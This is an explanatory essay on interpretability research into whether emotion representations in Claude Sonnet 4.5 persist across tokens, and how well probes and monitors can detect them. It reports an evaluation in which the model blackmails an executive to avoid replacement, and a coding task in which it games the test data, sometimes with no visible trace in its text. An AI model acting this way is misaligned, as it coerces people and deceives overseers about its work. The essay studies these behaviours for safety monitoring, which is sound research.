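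This is good evidence that late layers carry emotional context into later tokens, and the same vector detects it at several of them. But a difference between two matched prompts is easier to detect than a state in a single text. Suppose the "happy" reading varies from 1 to 9 across the words of the party description, and replacing "hard" with "good" adds 0.5 to each reading. A researcher who compares the two versions word by word will see the shift, but a monitor can't identify the version from a single reading of 5.2.

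### The colon before the response

Both experiments also showed a pronounced difference at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the response, and in the Tylenol experiment the difference was largest there. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this token with eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. In one, the user cheerfully plans to drive all night after 24 hours without sleep. The researchers compared the readings at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon, and averaged over the model's 20-token response.

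Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with readings in the response, compared with 0.59 for readings at the user's punctuation. So the colon carries information beyond the user's mood, and it is a sensible place to predict the tone of a reply.

Eight prompts is a small sample, and part of the correlation may not depend on the prompt. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in every scenario. If the calculation pools several emotions, a model that always replies with much warmth and little anger will produce a positive correlation even if its readings at the colon don't differ between prompts. The response readings are also averages over 20 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well any one of those tokens reflects the emotion.

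A larger experiment used a test scenario in which the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to lose some of its powers or be replaced, and discovers an executive's affair that it could use for blackmail. The researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times on an earlier snapshot of the model. The reading of the "desperate" vector at the colon tended to be higher for the versions that led to more blackmail. This reading can help rank the prompts, but it can't identify which runs of a prompt will end in blackmail, because all 50 runs have the same hidden state at the colon.

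### A signal that comes and goes

During longer responses, the readings rose and fell with the content. The researchers took over 6,000 transcripts of model evaluations and examined the 50 with the highest average reading for each vector. In one, a user asks how to get young, low-income customers of a game with gambling features to play more. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms in its reasoning, somewhat less active during the refusal, and much less active when the model offered to help with something else, so a detector that read only the closing sentence would have missed most of the signal.

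In a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, the "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt and rose with each failed test. It peaked as the model considered a solution that exploited a pattern in the test data, and fell once that solution passed. These examples were chosen because their average readings were high, so they illustrate the time course but don't show how common it is.

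Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, describes the same pattern in fiction. While Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking Claude's own at the end. A reading taken mid-story is therefore weak evidence of the tone of the surrounding conversation.

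The researchers also steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its hidden states throughout a task. In one version of the blackmail scenario, adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the typical length of a hidden state raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent. On the programming tasks, steering with the same vector could make the model cheat more often without any visible sign of desperation in its text. These results show that the model responds to a persistent signal when one is imposed, but they are not evidence that it maintains such a signal by itself.

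### The search for a chronic state

The emotion vectors came from stories that express emotions, so they might miss an emotion that a speaker has but isn't currently showing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a different probe to look for what they call a chronically represented state, present at all of a speaker's tokens whether or not it matters at the moment.

The researchers created five kinds of conversation. Each conversation opens with a preamble that describes how one speaker feels, using one of 15 emotions, and the kinds differ in how that emotion relates to what the speaker then says. The researchers combined all five kinds and trained one logistic regression probe on hidden states from that speaker's turns to choose among the 15 emotions. They tested the probe on a held-out tenth of the data, where guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

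| What the speaker does after the preamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and shows a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters show a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe scored well above chance in every condition, including those in which the speaker never showed the emotion, which could suggest a persistent emotional state. But it did better on speakers who were discussing someone else's feelings than on speakers who openly showed their own, which is odd for a detector of the speaker's emotion.

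The way the researchers produced the conversations may explain this. In four conditions, a language model was given the speaker's real emotion and then wrote the speaker's words. It was told to keep a hidden emotion out of the dialogue, but it may have left traces in the choice of words or events that a probe could learn to recognize. In the neutral condition, the researchers used existing conversations on everyday topics and had the model write only the preamble. The speaker's words therefore couldn't reveal the emotion unless particular conversations were paired with particular emotions. Accuracy in this condition fell to 38.6 percent.

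That is still almost six times the rate of guessing, so some information from the preamble probably does reach the speaker's later turns. The probe may be detecting a trace of the emotion word rather than an emotional state, because every preamble in this condition names the speaker's emotion. Adding preambles in which the word appears but describes nobody, such as a mention of a film about anger, could test this. Each accuracy also covers a whole condition, so it doesn't show whether the signal is present at every token or only at a few.

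The researchers then applied the probe to a large collection of ordinary documents and looked at the passages with the highest readings. These passages had little recognizable emotional content, and the readings were very low overall. In the same test of the original emotion vectors, the top passages had clearly illustrated each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the new probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training data. They wrote that if a chronic state exists, the model likely represents it nonlinearly or holds it in the key and value vectors of earlier tokens, where attention can recall it when needed.

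### Recall through keys and values

The second possibility makes a persistent signal unnecessary. Suppose a preamble states that David is desperate about his marriage, and a long conversation about gardening follows. The model keeps the keys and values for "desperate", but the tokens in which David describes his tomatoes may hardly attend to them. When a friend asks how things are at home, the first tokens of David's answer attend to them strongly, and the stored information can affect the next word.

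David's behavior is consistent throughout, but the emotion is decodable only at the preamble, because the stored keys and values are computed from the hidden states there, and at the start of the answer about home. A probe would not detect it at the tokens in between, such as a word about tomatoes, although attention could still retrieve it from the stored keys and values.

A persistent state would also depend on attention, so the two accounts differ in whether the model retrieves the information at every token or only when it is useful.

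An experiment with two people in one text supports selective recall. In each of 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When the text returned to one person, for example with the word "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. If the model kept both emotions active at all times, they should have been about equally visible at each mention. The finding also fits the earlier evidence that some models store a text's sentiment at its commas and read it from there.

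This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not block the attention that would carry out the recall. They could stop a word such as "her" from attending to the earlier description and check whether the emotion disappears. To test for a persistent state, they would also need to apply a probe trained for that purpose to the words between the two mentions.

### What a failed linear probe can rule out

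The failure on ordinary documents is evidence against the simplest kind of persistent state, a strong signal in one direction that means the same thing in every text. Such a signal would have been useful in all five conditions, so the regression should have found it. The failure is weaker evidence against other possibilities.

A state might be encoded nonlinearly. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, $p$, is 1 at words and −1 at punctuation, and a second entry is $s = p \cdot e$, where $e$ is 1 for a sad speaker and −1 for a happy one. If words and punctuation are equally common, $s$ averages zero for both speakers, and no weighted sum of $p$ and $s$ separates the speakers at all tokens. The product $p \cdot s$ equals $e$ at every token, so the state is always present, but a linear search would miss it. More flexible probes could find it, but they could also memorize more peculiarities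 of the training conversations, which was already a problem with the linear probe.

A state could also be too weak to find. The researchers could measure the sensitivity of their search by adding a fixed vector to all of a speaker's tokens in some conversations, training the probe in the same way, and seeing how small the vector can be before the probe misses it. In the blackmail experiment, a vector at 5 percent of the typical length was enough to change the model's behavior dramatically, so that may be a useful size to test. If the search reliably found planted vectors of that size, its failure to find a natural one would be much stronger evidence against such a state.

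The test on documents also has a weakness. A probe that detected unexpressed sadness should sometimes give a high reading on a sad character's remarks about the weather, and a short excerpt of those remarks would look unemotional. Inspecting top passages is therefore a poor way to judge a detector of hidden states. The result still counts against the probe, because openly emotional passages should have ranked highly too. A better test would use new conversations from a different source, with known emotions, and take readings from randomly chosen tokens.

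### Different readouts for different speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the direction of an emotion's signal depends on who is speaking. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. For each speaker's emotion, they computed one vector from the human's turns and another from the assistant's.

The researchers use "present-speaker vectors" for the emotion of whoever is speaking, and these were very similar whether the speaker was the assistant or the human. The other-speaker vectors, for the emotion of whoever is not speaking, also resembled each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic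 characters.

Suppose the assistant is sad and the human is happy for an entire conversation.

| Whose turn it is | Present-speaker vectors show | Other-speaker vectors show |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Sad | Happy |
| Human | Happy | Sad |

A monitor that uses the present-speaker vector for sadness will detect the assistant's sadness during the assistant's turns. When the human speaks, the reading drops, although the assistant's state hasn't changed. If the human were sad, the reading would rise during the human's turns. Adding the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for sadness would give a high reading throughout, whichever of the two was sad. So no fixed combination of these vectors can track one speaker's emotion at every token. A monitor could switch between the vectors according to whose turn it is, which requires the emotion to be decodable during both speakers' turns but doesn't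 require it to be persistently encoded.

The other-speaker vectors seem to represent partly how the current speaker will react, as well as the other person's emotion. The vector for an angry partner most resembled the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Steering the model with the vector for a frightened partner made it offer reassurance.

The researchers also computed vectors from conversations in which a speaker hides an emotion, and found separate directions that they call emotion deflection vectors. The one for anger was active when people claimed not to be angry in situations that might well anger them, and when the model calmly answered users who insulted it. The ordinary "angry" vector was not active in those calm answers. Steering with a deflection vector typically made a character deny the emotion and had little effect on blackmail, so these vectors probably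 represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather than the suppressed emotion itself. The anger deflection vector was also active on some very friendly messages, which the researchers could not explain.

### Related evidence from open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so outside researchers can't repeat the search on the same model. Sofroniew and colleagues cite studies of emotion in other models, including one by Soligo and colleagues on expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Work on how models express or recognize emotions supports the existence of emotion representations, but replicating the search for a chronic state would require conversations in which a speaker has a known emotion that the words don't reveal.

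The closest comparison on open models is *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which studied character traits such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues instructed versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to show or avoid a trait, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each response, and subtracted the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it. The projection of the last prompt token's hidden state onto the resulting vector predicted how strongly the response would show the trait.

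A vector made from response tokens also works before the response begins, which suggests that the two positions share a direction, as the colon experiment suggests for emotions. But a few tokens could account for most of an average over the response, and a reading at the end of the prompt can only identify prompts that tend to bring out a trait. It is still unknown whether an arbitrary token in the middle of a response would show the trait.

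### What "broadcast" means in the global workspace study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a later study from Anthropic, seems at first to be evidence for a state that reaches every token. It compares language models with global workspace theory's account of consciousness in the brain. According to this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them.

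The researchers looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations that the model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions $t'$, and averages this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right].$$

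Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$, normalizing the result, and multiplying by the model's output matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the hidden states that these words describe.

In this study, "broadcast" means that many circuits can use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, both where circuits write to the residual stream and where they read from it. They state that the broadcast takes place within a single pass through the layers. It happens only in a band of layers. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the final layers they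 turn into predictions of the next token.

Some of the circuits that read the J-space may be attention heads, which can carry its contents to other positions. But a later token receives those contents only if a head there attends to a position that holds them. The formula's averaging over later positions doesn't change this. A hidden state at token 10 can affect token 40 through direct attention even if tokens 11 to 39 contain no trace of it. The lens can therefore find information that the model will use later without showing that the tokens in between hold it.

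### How long the contents last

Some content lasts for several tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the readings while the model was writing numbers. Since the numbers have nothing to do with introspection, the model was holding an instructed topic in its hidden states during another task. But the response was very short, and the prompt had explicitly asked the model to introspect. The same readings also included "halfway" and "done", which describe progress and so have to change as the model counts.

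In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, discuss the Anthropic study. They had exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while the work was in progress. They report that the J-space typically contains one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, and that these change abruptly when the topic changes. An idea may therefore be stable within a passage, but a state meant to last for a whole response would have to survive every change of topic. Because the J-space holds so few ideas, keeping the state there at every token could also crowd out more urgent ones.

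A state can shape a whole response without depending on the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. The language of the text was evidently available elsewhere for routine writing. A monitor that relied on the J-space would have reported French while the model was writing Spanish.

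Dehaene and Naccache see the transformer's lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain, where loops between regions keep the contents of the workspace active. A transformer has such a loop only through the tokens it writes. Dehaene and Naccache add that all past tokens remain available to attention, however far back they are, so the model probably has a very different sense of time.

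They also proposed a test that comes close to measuring persistence. Animals can learn without awareness that a tone predicts a puff of air if the two overlap. But according to the theory, they need conscious access if a second or two separates the tone from the puff, because the brain must keep the tone active during the gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" at the start and "river" at the end, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's completions at longer gaps but had no effect when the two words were adjacent.

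This shows that the J-space helps connect distant words, but not that it holds "violin" throughout the gap. The model might write a usable representation at "violin" and retrieve it at the end, and removing the J-space at either position would disrupt that too. Removing it only at the unrelated words in between would distinguish the two explanations. If performance dropped, the words in the gap would be helping to carry the information. If performance stayed the same, the model could retrieve the information by attention alone, which the animal cannot do.
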